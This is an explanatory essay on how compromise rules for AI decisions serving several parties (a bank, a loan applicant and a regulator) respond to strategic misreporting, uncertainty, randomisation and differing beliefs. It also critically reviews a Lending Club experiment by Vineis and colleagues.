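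Range scaling stops a party from exaggerating how much it has at stake overall, but the party can still misstate its reward for the middle action. If the bank claims that the lower amount is as good as refusal, the choice under the range-scaled sum switches to the lower amount, which wins by 2.36 to 2.00.

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes the applicant's tactic in a different setting, the egalitarian division of goods. It finds that a party gains by understating the value of what it is about to receive and overstating the value of what goes to others, and compares this to a familiar bargaining tactic.

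To gain from lying, a party needs to know something about the other reports. Suppose the bank's reward for the full loan were 0.08, and the applicant reported 0.05 for the lower amount. Maximin would then refuse the loan, leaving the applicant with 0.10 instead of 0.60. A bank that handles thousands of applications can learn which reports work, while most applicants get one try. So a rule that rewards lying probably favours the bank in the long run, even though the applicant has the most profitable lie in the table.

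### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misstating its rewards. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few rules have this property. Suppose a rule accepts every combination of rankings and always returns a single action, and at least three actions can win. Then either the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same party's favourite among those actions, or some party can sometimes gain by lying.

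One proof uses the rule to build a group ranking, placing one action above another if the rule picks it when both are moved to the top of every party's ranking with their relative order unchanged. If the rule is strategyproof, this group ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator.

Asking for rewards instead of rankings doesn't help. Suppose two possible reports from the bank both rank refusal first, the lower amount second and the full loan last. With the other parties' reports fixed, the first leads to refusal and the second to the lower amount. A bank whose true rewards match the second report would then gain by sending the first. Leaving ties aside, a strategyproof rule that returns a single action can therefore use only the ranking implied by each party's rewards, so the theorem still applies.

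The theorem leaves some exceptions. Majority rule between granting and refusing is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With more than two actions, a strategyproof rule is still possible if preferences are single-peaked, as in the original loan case. Each party names its favourite amount and the officer lends the middle one. Here the bank names zero and the other two parties name the full amount, so the officer grants the full loan, and the bank can't change this by naming a different amount.

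The van buyer, who would rather have no loan than a small one, breaks this rule. The bank asks for no loan, the regulator for the lower amount and the van buyer for the full amount, so the officer lends the lower amount, which the van buyer likes least. If the van buyer instead claims to want no loan, the officer refuses the loan, which is the van buyer's second choice.

Gibbard extended the analysis in 1977 to rules that return lotteries over actions. If such a rule accepts all preferences over three or more actions, is strategyproof, and selects an action whenever everyone ranks it first, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one party with fixed probabilities and takes that party's top-ranked action.

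### Misreporting in Nash bargaining

Nash's bargaining solution gives a cautious party less, which is a reason for that party to hide its caution. Suppose two parties divide £1,000 and get nothing if they disagree. The first values a share *x* of the money at *xᵃ* and the second values the rest at (1 − *x*)*ᵇ*, where an exponent of 1 means neutral about risk and a lower one means more cautious. The Nash product is highest at

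x = a / (a + b)

A cautious first party with *a* = 1/2 facing a neutral second party gets £333 if it reports truthfully and £500 if it claims to be neutral. Raising the reported *a* increases the first party's share whatever the second party reports, so its best report is the highest value allowed. If neither can claim to enjoy risk, both report 1 and split the money equally.

This is an instance of a general result in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979). When everyone knows that both parties want more of the good, and only their attitudes to risk are private, each party does best to act as little averse to risk as it can. The lies remove both the penalty for caution and the influence of the parties' real attitudes to risk, so an arbitrator could have divided the money equally without asking about them.

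With several goods, the parties can also misstate which goods they like. Sobel (1981) studied this case in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*. A party no longer has one lie that is best against every opponent. But for many bargaining rules, the equilibria in which both parties report linear utilities lead to roughly what a market would produce if each party started with half of every good.

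Limiting what people can report doesn't always stop them from gaining by lying. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example of Nash bargaining in which every utility is either 0 or 1, and one person still raises their expected utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting.

A party can also misstate its disagreement point, which is the reward it gets if there is no agreement. Suppose the bank and the other parties would all truly get 0 without an agreement. If the bank claims to have another use for its money worth 0.45, the Nash solution switches from granting the loan to refusing it. An outsider may find that claim harder to check than the profit on a loan.

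### Menus

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. Each party has a menu of possible results that depends only on the other parties' reports. A rule is strategyproof exactly when the result is always each party's favourite from that party's menu.

If a party's report can't change its menu and the rule always picks its favourite from that menu, the party can't gain by lying. Conversely, suppose the party can never gain by lying, and let its menu contain every result it could bring about by some report. The rule must then pick the party's favourite from the menu, because otherwise the party could gain by sending the report that leads to the favourite.

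In the loan case, the applicant's and the regulator's rewards add up to 1.65 for the full loan, 1.20 for the lower amount and 0.50 for refusal. The bank's report can add between 0 and 1 to each total. The bank can therefore make either loan win, but it can raise refusal only to 1.50, which is below the full loan's 1.65. Its menu under the sum is thus the full loan and the lower amount. The bank's lie works because it prefers the lower amount, while the rule picks the full loan when the bank reports truthfully.

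### Payments

One way out is to put prices on the menu. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after three economists, selects the action with the highest reported sum and charges each party for the loss it causes the others. To price an action for the bank, add up the other parties' rewards for it and subtract the result from the highest total those parties could have had. The loan prices, in units of reward, are:

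| Party | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Applicant | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Regulator | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

With honest reports, the officer grants the full loan and the applicant pays 0.10. If the bank instead reports 0, 1 and 1, the officer grants the lower amount, but the bank pays 0.45 for a gain of 0.15.

With these prices, a party never does better by misstating its rewards. Its true reward minus its price equals the sum of its true reward and the others' reported rewards, minus a number it can't affect. So each party wants the rule to maximise that sum, and the rule does this when the party tells the truth.

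The mechanism requires payments in money, and a unit of reward must be worth the same number of pounds to everyone. A poor applicant may value the loan highly and still be unable to pay for it. The payment also has to leave the group. If the bank received the applicant's 0.10, it would have a reason to misreport its rewards to increase that payment.

Two parties can also cheat together. If the regulator reports 0.80 for the full loan instead of 0.65, the full loan would win even without the applicant, so the applicant pays nothing. The regulator still pays nothing either. It would also be odd to require a regulator to pay whenever its view changed a lending decision.

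### Votes that ignore intensity

Another way to remove the incentive to misstate rewards is to ask each party only which of two options it prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues study an AI system that makes many choices between two options, where each person's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In voting by issue, each choice has its own vote, and extra support for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen. They prove that this method is strategyproof. Because rewards add up across choices and a vote on one choice affects no other, a person does best to vote honestly on each.

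A bank could use this for a stack of loan applications, each of which it must grant or refuse. The proof doesn't cover a bank that can fund only one of two loans, because a vote for the first would also be a vote against the second. It also doesn't cover a choice among three actions for one applicant.

The drawback is that a nearly indifferent majority can defeat a minority with a great deal at stake, as when two weak preferences for granting beat the bank's strong preference against it. Simply asking the bank how strongly it objects would not be strategyproof, because it would always claim to object strongly.

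Voting by issue also describes one common way of training language models. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model fitted to pooled comparisons has, on average, the same effect on everyone as drawing a random judge for each question and following that judge's answer. This result assumes that the training questions are typical of those the model will face, and that the model picks its answers at random according to its fitted probabilities. If the judges also answer without mistakes, the method is strategyproof. A system that always returns the highest-scoring option can behave like a Borda count, which the bank could manipulate by pretending to prefer the lower amount to refusal.

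### Random dictatorship

If one of the three parties is picked uniformly at random to decide, the applicant gets the full loan with probability 2/3 and a refusal with probability 1/3. No party has a reason to lie, because its report matters only when it is picked. The rule never selects the lower amount, because that is no party's favourite.

The draw can be worse for everyone than choosing one option for certain. The flexible applicant expects 0.70 from the draw, the bank 0.40 and the regulator about 0.57. Choosing the lower amount for certain would give them 0.80, 0.45 and 0.60.

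Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly compared with the highest total reward, but this result depends on where the reward scale has its zero. They measure gains relative to choosing an action at random, so one party's loss can cancel another's gain. If rewards can't be negative and each of three parties is equally likely to be picked, the expected total is always at least a third of the highest total, because each party gets its favourite action a third of the time.

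When the bank has a great deal at stake, random dictatorship gives an expected total of 0.36, compared with the maximum of 1.00 from refusing. Even tossing a coin between granting and refusing would do better, with an expected total of 0.52.

### Limiting how much a lie can gain

Some manipulation may be acceptable if nobody can gain much from it. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, study voters who divide a budget between projects, each caring only about the total share that goes to projects they approve. The mathematics is the same for a lottery over actions. Florian Brandl and co-authors had earlier proved that no strategyproof rule in this setting is both efficient and guaranteed to give every voter something.

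If a rule maximises the Nash product and can choose lotteries, a lie can at most double the liar's expected reward, for any non-negative rewards. The lottery chosen under honest reports passes the proportional fairness test, so switching to any other lottery changes the parties' rewards by percentages that add up to at most zero. If a lie more than doubled the liar's reward, the other parties' percentage changes would therefore add up to less than −100%, and the product of their rewards would fall below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its honest level. But Aziz and colleagues show that one party's report can't push the others' product that low.

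The guarantee fails if the rule must choose a single action and can't use lotteries. For example, if granting a loan gives the bank 0.01 and the applicant 1.00, while refusing it gives the bank 0.90 and the applicant 0.01, the products of their rewards are 0.010 and 0.009, so the rule grants the loan. If the bank instead reports a reward of 0 for granting, the rule refuses the loan and the bank gets 0.90, which is 90 times as much. If the rule could use lotteries, it would give each action a probability of about one half. The bank would then expect about 0.45 from telling the truth, and lying could at most about double that, since the bank can't get more than 0.90.

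Under leximin, the most a party can gain by misstating its rewards grows with the number of options. In one example, seven voters divide a budget between projects *a*, *b* and *c*. Two approve only *a*, three approve *a* and *b*, one approves *b* and *c*, and one approves only *c*. Leximin gives half the money to *a* and half to *c*. If the voter who approves *b* and *c* claims to approve only *b*, each project gets a third, and the share of the budget going to projects that voter actually approves rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

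In simulations, Aziz and colleagues found that someone could gain by lying under the Nash product in almost every case, though never by much. They also proved that no rule satisfying average fair share, a demanding fairness condition, can guarantee a limit below two, so any such rule will sometimes reward lying. Average fair share requires that whenever all members of a group approve a common project, their average utility is at least the group's share of the voters.

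### Offers and counter-offers

A designer can also set up a negotiation whose equilibrium is a good compromise, without asking the parties to report their rewards. Echenique and Núñez design one for two parties. The first party offers a set of outcomes. The second either picks one, which ends the negotiation, or replies with another set at least as large, from which the first must choose.

In the loan example, if the applicant offers only the full loan, the bank can reply with only refusal. If the applicant offers all three actions, the bank picks refusal. The applicant's best offer is the full loan and the lower amount together. The bank then either picks the lower amount or replies with two actions of its own, and its best reply also leads to the lower amount. The result is the same if the bank goes first.

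Echenique and Núñez prove the general result for a continuous range of outcomes, under a mild condition on preferences. Every equilibrium in which both parties plan sensibly at each stage leads to a compromise as Echenique and Núñez define it, and every such compromise results from some equilibrium. The arbitrator must be able to measure the size of a set but doesn't need to know anything about what the parties want.

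Asking the parties for their rewards would not work, because a party can gain by lying. Suppose two parties must choose a point between 0 and 1, and each prefers points closer to its favourite. If the favourites are 0 and 1/2, the compromise is 1/3. But the second party can move the compromise to 1/2, its true favourite, by claiming that its favourite is 1.

Taking turns matters too. Echenique and Núñez prove that when the options are points on a line, both people move at once, and small changes in their moves have only small effects, only a mechanism that makes one person a dictator can guarantee efficient results in equilibrium.

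The drawback is that the parties must know each other's preferences well enough to predict the replies. An applicant who underestimates how much the bank dislikes large loans may make the wrong offer. The procedure also leaves out the regulator.

People may not answer honestly even under a strategyproof rule. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* finds that people keep shading their bids even when telling the truth is strictly the best strategy. A designer therefore has to explain convincingly why honesty is in people's interest.

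### The robustness certificate

The November 2025 version of the paper by Vineis and colleagues takes a different approach, which leaves the rule as it is and tries to limit the damage. Suppose some of the parties form a coalition and each can shift any of its expected rewards by up to δ. The theorem gives a lower limit for the rule's composite score, the weighted mix of measures such as accuracy and fairness by which the designer judges it:

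score after the lie ≥ S_τ − δG − δ²β / (2τ²μ²) − κτ

S_τ is the score before the lie, calculated with a softmax in place of the rule's usual argmax. A lower temperature τ makes the softmax more likely to pick the highest-scoring action. The bound then subtracts three penalties:

- The gradient term, δG, estimates the damage from a small lie. G adds up how sensitive the smoothed score is to each of the coalition's rewards.
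- The curvature term, with the constant β, allows for the sensitivity changing as the lie gets bigger. The margin μ keeps all rewards between μ and 1 − μ.
- The smoothing term, κτ, covers the difference between the softmax and the argmax.

Lowering τ shrinks the smoothing term but enlarges the curvature term. Their sum is smallest at

τ* = (δ²β / (κμ²))^(1/3)

The bound's usefulness depends on β and κ, which Vineis and colleagues leave unspecified. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.80, δ is 0.05, μ is 0.1 and G is 0.5. If β is 0.01 and κ is 0.1, the best bound is about 0.73, which would be reassuring. If both constants are 1, the bound is about −0.17, which is useless because the composite score can't fall below 0.

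The smoothing term also relies on the doubtful assumption that the gap between softmax and argmax is at most κτ for every lie the theorem allows. Close enough to a tie, a softmax gives two actions almost equal probabilities at any temperature τ, while an argmax picks one of them, so the gap needn't shrink as τ does. The assumption is weakest for lies that change the decision, because they have to move the scores past a tie.

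Another result is supposed to show when lies leave the ranking of the rules unchanged, but its proof has a gap. The proof compares each rule's smoothed score after the lie with its exact score before the lie, using a bound that applies only when both scores come from the same rewards.

The theorem also covers only fairly small lies, because δ must be less than the distance from each of the coalition's rewards to the nearer limit, μ or 1 − μ. The applicant's reward of 1.00 is at the limit once the program lowers it to 1 − μ, so the theorem covers no lie by a coalition that includes the applicant. If only the bank might lie and μ is 0.1, the theorem covers shifts of less than 0.20. Shifts that small can still change the decision, since the bank can switch the sum's choice to the lower amount by moving two of its reports by 0.16 each.

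Even with known constants, the certificate wouldn't give anyone a reason to be honest. It limits the damage to the designer's score, which is an average or total over many applications. One applicant's lie would hardly change that score, but it could still raise their own reward from 0.60 to 1.00.

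## What changes when outcomes are uncertain, chance is allowed or beliefs differ?

Even if every party is honest, the reward matrix doesn't show how rewards vary, because each number in it is an average over outcomes. For the full loan, the bank's average is 0.30, but its actual reward will be 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how much the borrower repays.

### Averaging first or combining first

In a simpler case, a bank and an applicant can agree on either a fixed-rate or a variable-rate loan. Interest rates are equally likely to rise or fall. With the variable-rate loan, the bank gets a reward of 0.90 and the applicant 0.10 if rates rise, and the reverse if they fall. The fixed-rate loan gives each of them 0.40 either way.

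If the program averages across outcomes first, each party expects 0.50 from the variable rate, so maximin selects it. If the program combines the parties' rewards first, it takes the worst-off party's reward in each outcome, which is 0.10 both times, so maximin selects the fixed rate. Economists call the first order *ex ante* (before the event) and the second *ex post* (after it).

| Rule | Variable rate, averaging first | Variable rate, combining first | Fixed rate |
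|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The order makes no difference to the sum, because the average of a total equals the total of the averages. For the minimum, averaging first always gives a score at least as high:

minᵢ E[Rᵢ] ≥ E[minᵢ Rᵢ]

Fairness in expectation and fairness after the results are known differ most when different parties do badly in different outcomes. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an extreme example using envy-freeness, the condition that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. One division is envy-free in expectation but has only a 1% chance of being envy-free once the results are known, while another is not envy-free in expectation but has a 99% chance of being envy-free afterwards.

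Vineis and colleagues average first, so a designer who wants to combine first has to keep all 27 rewards and the probabilities.

Both orders have a drawback. Combining first can overrule everybody, as it does here by selecting the fixed-rate loan when both parties expect more from the variable-rate one. Averaging first selects the variable-rate loan, even though the loan officer knows in advance that maximin will rank it below the fixed-rate loan whichever way rates move.

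Milder rules have the same problem. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) compare two gambles in which a coin toss decides which of two people gets the larger reward. The rewards are 9 and 81 in the first gamble, and 25 and 64 in the second. Each person's expected reward is slightly higher in the first gamble (45 against 44.5), but a rule that adds up the square roots of the rewards after the toss favours the second, by 13 to 12.

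The choice also affects public policy. According to Mongin and Pivato, Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico observed that combining first typically justifies spending more to prevent disasters such as pandemics, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people severely.

A weakness of combining first is that its result depends on how finely the designer describes the outcomes. If the program records only whether the borrower repaid, not the interest rate, the variable-rate loan has a single outcome, worth 0.50 to each party, and wins. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse constructed a case in which the preferred option keeps switching as the descriptions become more detailed.

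### Ten loans and three refusals

Maximin can do better with a lottery than with any single action. If the officer lends the lower amount with probability *p* and otherwise refuses, the bank expects 0.60 − 0.15*p* and the applicant 0.10 + 0.50*p*. These are equal at *p* = 10/13, where both expect about 0.485 and the regulator about 0.554. The worst-off party's expected reward rises from 0.45 to about 0.485.

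A lottery never raises the sum above that of the best single action, but here it raises the product slightly, from 0.1950 to 0.1951. The lottery that maximizes the product chooses the full loan about 94% of the time and the lower amount otherwise. It also passes the proportional fairness test, which no single action did.

A bank could read the maximin lottery as a policy for 13 identical applicants, in which ten get the lower amount and three get nothing. The bank takes part in all 13 decisions, so it gets an average reward of 0.485, but ten of the applicants each get a reward of 0.60 and the other three get 0.10.

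If the officer served the first ten applicants in alphabetical order, the other three can say that they never had a chance. A random draw answers that complaint, but another remains. Lending the lower amount to everybody would have given each applicant 0.60 for certain. The draw cuts this to an expected 0.485 to raise the bank's average by 0.035. So all 13 applicants had reason to object before the draw, and the whole loss falls on the three who were not drawn.

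*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues that maximising expected utility behind equal chances treats equals equally beforehand but does not rule out extreme inequality afterwards. Randomising also does not help a designer who wants a guarantee that holds every time. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves this for goods that arrive one by one. The same is true of a single loan, because if every action the lottery might select meets the guarantee, the officer could choose one of those actions without a lottery.

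The number of draws also matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that a random dictatorship has the same expected effect whether the program draws one person to settle every question or draws again for each. But if the three parties in the loan case have equal chances, all 13 applicants are refused a third of the time with a single draw. With 13 separate draws, the chance of that is about one in 1.6 million. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare, but the guarantee applies to an average over all the system's decisions. It therefore protects a bank, which is involved in many decisions, better than an applicant who appears once.

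The case for chance is stronger when a strict cut-off would treat nearly identical applicants in opposite ways. With a cut-off at a repayment probability of 0.50, an applicant at 0.51 gets a loan and one at 0.49 doesn't. Gupta and colleagues study policies in which the chance of approval rises smoothly with the forecast, so these two applicants might have chances of 55% and 45%. In their experiments, this did much more to reduce inequality between groups than to help the worst-off group. They add that lenders would need to justify their use of chance, explain it and make it auditable, and they suggest limiting it to the most uncertain cases.

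Chance can also make it easier to get honest reports. In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study where to put a facility when people report their own locations. If everyone lives along one road, the planner can toss a coin between the two outermost reported locations. This method is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by lying, and it makes the largest expected distance as small as possible. If two people live two kilometres apart, each expects to travel one kilometre, as they would if the facility were halfway between them, but one of them always travels two. If the planner instead judges a method by the average distance travelled by whoever ends up furthest away, no strategyproof method can guarantee a result less than 50% above the ideal.

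### Diamond's objection

Suppose a bank has money for only one loan and two equally good applicants, Ann and Ben. The loan is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and a refusal is worth 0. The loan officer can give the loan to Ann or toss a coin to choose between them. The expected total is 1 in either case, so a rule that adds up rewards ranks the two options equally.

In 1967, Peter Diamond used an example like this against Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums. Under expected utility theory, someone who is indifferent between giving the loan to Ann and giving it to Ben must also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake", and concluded that a social decision-maker shouldn't have to follow the theory.

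Maximin agrees with Diamond if the program averages first, since the toss scores 0.5 and the certain loan to Ann scores 0. If the program combines first, both options score 0, because somebody always ends up with nothing. Diamond's example is therefore a problem for some egalitarians as well as utilitarians. Mongin and Pivato point out that it affects anyone who considers the two final results equally good and judges a gamble only by its possible results.

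Harsanyi replied in 1975 that social decision-makers should obey the same standards of rationality as everyone else. Sen answered that this assumes we already know what those standards are. Sen had also noted that Diamond's objection is limited because it requires comparing how well off the two people are, not just their gains.

Harsanyi's other, more interesting reply is that before anyone knew who would be Ann and who would be Ben, each person had an equal chance of being either. On this view, the "great lottery of life" has already given Ben his fair chance, so a coin toss adds nothing. Simon Grant and co-authors later argued that a lottery over who someone is need not follow the same rules as a lottery over what they get. That seems right for a bank, since few people would accept a loan officer's favouritism on the ground that they might have been born as the favourite.

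A utilitarian could instead lower Ben's reward when he is refused without a fair chance, so that the sum favours the toss. This is a reasonable way to keep the sum, but it requires rewards that depend on how the officer made the decision, and the pipeline's rewards depend only on the context, the action and the outcome.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) agrees with Diamond and proposes a planner who chooses at random, with probabilities that reflect people's utilities. It also recommends random choice when preferences form a majority cycle, as they do in the van buyer's case.

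### Deciding before or after the facts are known

Parties can apply a rule once they know which situation they are in, or agree beforehand on a plan for every situation. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the bank and the applicant each get 1 whatever they do. In the second, they must divide a gain worth up to 1 to the bank or up to 0.20 to the applicant, and can choose any mixture of the two extremes.

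| Rule | Expected rewards if they decide afterwards (bank, applicant) | Expected rewards if they decide beforehand (bank, applicant) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| Nash product | 0.75, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| Maximin | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.58 |

Under the Nash product, the applicant does worse by agreeing beforehand. Both parties already expect a good reward from the first situation, so a low reward for the applicant in the second lowers the product less than it would if the second were considered alone.

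Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about the timing effect. The first shows that a Pareto efficient rule must maximise a sum of rewards, possibly weighted, if it never matters whether the decision is made before or after the uncertainty is resolved. The second weakens the timing condition, requiring only that nobody loses by deciding beforehand, and adds contraction independence, one of Nash's axioms. Only maximising the sum and the egalitarian rule, which equalises rewards, meet these conditions.

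Under the egalitarian rule, deciding before the outcome is known can help everyone. Suppose one party can have up to 1 or the other up to a third, and a coin toss decides which party has the higher maximum. Equalising after the toss gives each of them 0.25. If they agree before the toss that whoever has the higher maximum takes everything, each expects 0.50. The same effect appears in the 13 applications, where maximin reaches 0.45 if the officer decides each one separately and 0.485 if one policy covers them all.

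Two later results use similar conditions to support the range-scaled sum, with each party's scale running from its disagreement point to its ideal. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives this rule from Nash's axioms, with contraction independence replaced by a weak form of Myerson's linearity condition. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) derives the same rule from the requirement that randomising between actions never makes the group better or worse off, along with other standard axioms. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets this requirement. Anyone who accepts Diamond's argument that randomising can be an improvement will reject the requirement.

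### Whose forecast counts?

All the calculations for the loan have used one forecast of repayment. For the risky applicant, the probabilities were 0.2 for full repayment, 0.2 for partial repayment and 0.6 for none. The regulator, which sees data from many lenders, might put them at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. On the regulator's forecast, the bank's expected reward is 0.60 for granting the full loan and 0.30 for refusing it. On the original forecast, it is 0.30 for granting the loan and 0.60 for refusing it. If the bank believes the original forecast, an officer who wants to serve the bank's interests has to decide whether to trust the bank's judgement about which decision serves them.

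Vineis and colleagues avoid the question by using one outcome model for every party. But if the bank trains that model, the bank's beliefs may shape the other parties' rows without anyone noticing.

Using each party's own forecast for its own row leads to a contradiction, even though it looks more respectful. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result about this in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved another in 1995. Mongin and Pivato explain the second for two parties. If both parties and the decision-maker follow expected utility theory, the decision-maker respects unanimous preferences, and the parties agree on at least one comparison, then parties with different values must have identical probabilities.

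The variable-rate loan shows why. Let the bank give rising rates a probability of 0.8 and the applicant give them 0.2. Respecting unanimity forces the decision-maker to maximise a weighted sum of the parties' expected rewards, as in Harsanyi's theorem. With equal weights, the sum is proportional to

0.8 × R_bank(rise) + 0.2 × R_bank(fall) + 0.2 × R_applicant(rise) + 0.8 × R_applicant(fall)

The bank's reward counts four times as much as the applicant's if rates rise, and a quarter as much if they fall. But under expected utility theory, the decision-maker's values can't depend on which way rates move, so the balance between the parties should be the same in both cases. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the two ratios are equal only if the bank and the applicant assign the same probabilities to the rate movements.

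### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The most doubtful assumption is that a decision-maker should always respect unanimous preferences. If the fixed-rate loan is now worth 0.60 to each party, the bank and the applicant both prefer the variable rate, from which each expects 0.74 (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10). But they agree only because each is confident that rates will move in its own favour. On any single forecast, their expected rewards from the variable rate add up to 1.00, compared with 1.20 from the fixed rate, so at least one of them must be mistaken. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

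Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed following a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that the options depend on. The decision-maker then adds up the parties' rewards with one set of weights and averages their probabilities with another. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes later work that extends this averaging to parties who each have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

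Averaging forecasts can still lose information. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, an applicant is in one of three financial situations, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. The bank's records rule out the third situation and the regulator's rule out the first. The bank therefore gives the first situation a probability of 96%, the regulator gives the third 96%, and both give the second 4%. Averaging their forecasts also gives the second 4%, although the two sets of records together prove it is the true one.

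The proposed restriction on unanimity also fails here. Suppose one loan is good for both parties in the first and third situations, and another is good for both only in the second. Both parties think the first loan has a 96% chance of being the good one, so their agreement counts under the restriction, but both are wrong. The parties should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their forecasts.

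### Settling bets over time

Sometimes parties have heard each other's evidence and still disagree. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what plan two such parties should give to a machine that will act for both of them. If a plan is efficient by each party's own beliefs, the machine can't keep their weights fixed. It has to multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed:

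current weight of party *i* ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far)

For example, suppose the bank expects 40% of a certain kind of loan to be repaid, the regulator expects 80%, and both treat the loans as independent. The two parties start with equal weights. After one repayment, the regulator's weight is two-thirds, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), and after two it is 80%. If the first two borrowers default instead, the bank's weight rises to 90%. When the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

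Relying more on the better forecaster's predictions makes sense, but the machine also gives that person's *interests* more weight, which is stranger. Critch explains this as settling a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 27, while an equal split gives each only 20. A robot that puts fixed weights on their interests can't carry out this plan, and whatever it does instead, at least one of them expects less than 27.

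But the cake bet is also a case of spurious unanimity. If the same forecast is used for both Alice and Bob, the expected values of the bet add up to 30, whatever the forecast, compared with 40 for the equal split. If red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth an average of 15 to each of them, and both would do better to share the cake equally.

Whether that is an objection depends on who is choosing. Critch wants two companies or countries to agree to share control of a machine, and they are more likely to agree to a plan that looks good by their own beliefs. A public authority that decides for other people has less reason to arrange bets between them. For example, a loan applicant who was too optimistic about repaying would lose influence when they defaulted, which is probably when they most need protection.

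Critch acknowledges the result's limits. Giving one party all the weight is also efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't make a plan fair. The theorem assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. It also assumes that their reports are honest, although a party could gain by misstating its forecasts or its rewards.

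## What have experiments and real uses shown?

Experiments on compromise functions usually have to invent part of their setup. Some use real records of loans or medical treatment with made-up preferences for the parties. Others survey real people about their preferences and then simulate the decisions. Both kinds can show how the rules behave, as long as the reader keeps track of which parts are real.

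### Lending Club loans

Vineis and colleagues tested their pipeline on Lending Club's records, but no real bank, applicant or regulator took part. Instead, the researchers wrote a rule for each party's rewards, based on what such a party typically wants:

- The bank wants profit, so its reward is highest when the borrower repays in full.
- The applicant wants the loan, preferably the full amount, with some allowance for the burden of repaying it.
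- The regulator wants a stable financial system but also wants vulnerable applicants to get credit.

They added uniform random noise to these rewards and trained a random forest to predict them for each party.

The experiment compared the compromise functions with simpler strategies. The forecast-only baseline matches the action to the predicted outcome, and each single-party baseline chooses the action one party would like best. An "oracle" that is given what every borrower will do shows how well a perfect forecast would perform. The measures included accuracy, demographic parity (how similar approval rates are between groups), the lender's profits and losses, and how often each strategy granted the full loan or the lower amount. Vineis and colleagues ran the experiment four times, with different random choices by the computer each time, and averaged the results.

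The baselines tended to be more accurate, while the compromise functions did better on demographic parity and used a wider mix of actions. The paper presents these results in charts and text, without a table of values, so it is hard to say how large the differences were.

The accuracy result is almost true by definition. If the "correct" action is the one that matches what the borrower later did, then lending the lower amount to someone who would have repaid the full loan counts as a mistake, even if all three parties are content with it. A strategy that aims only to match actions to outcomes should therefore score highest on accuracy.

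The parity result is more interesting, but it has at least two possible explanations. The regulator's rewards favour credit for vulnerable applicants, so the researchers built some fairness into the experiment. The compromise functions may also produce more equal approval rates by approving more people. Suppose full repayment is the most likely outcome for 60% of one group and 40% of another, and default is the most likely outcome for everyone else. The forecast-only baseline then approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, a gap of 20 percentage points. Lending everybody the lower amount would close the gap while ignoring all differences between applicants. To separate the two explanations, one could run the experiment without the regulator and compare strategies that approve the same share of applicants.

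Vineis and colleagues also tried more self-interested rewards, where the bank values a loan only when it expects full repayment and the applicant wants approval however likely repayment is. This sharpened the trade-off between performance and fairness. For the risky applicant in the loan matrix, who has a 20% chance of repaying in full and a 20% chance of repaying in part, the bank's expected reward for the full loan would fall from 0.30 to 0.20 if partial repayment became worthless to it. The applicant's would stay at 1.00, and this wider gap makes it harder for any single action to satisfy both parties.

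When the researchers in the lending study changed only the reward rules, the trade-off changed too. This is probably the study's most useful result, because the researchers had invented those rules. A bank would therefore need realistic rewards before it could learn much from the charts about how much fairness would cost it. The added noise consists of random errors that average out to zero, so it tests whether a rule copes with imprecise rewards, but not whether it copes with rewards that are wrong in the same direction for every applicant.

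When the researchers improved the forecasts with a more powerful model or more training data, the single-objective strategies became more accurate and profitable. The other measures didn't improve in proportion, and the relative performance of the compromise functions stayed much the same. This makes sense if some parties care little about the outcome. An applicant who wants the loan whether or not they repay it has the same expected rewards under any forecast, so a better forecast mainly changes the bank's expected rewards and some of the regulator's.

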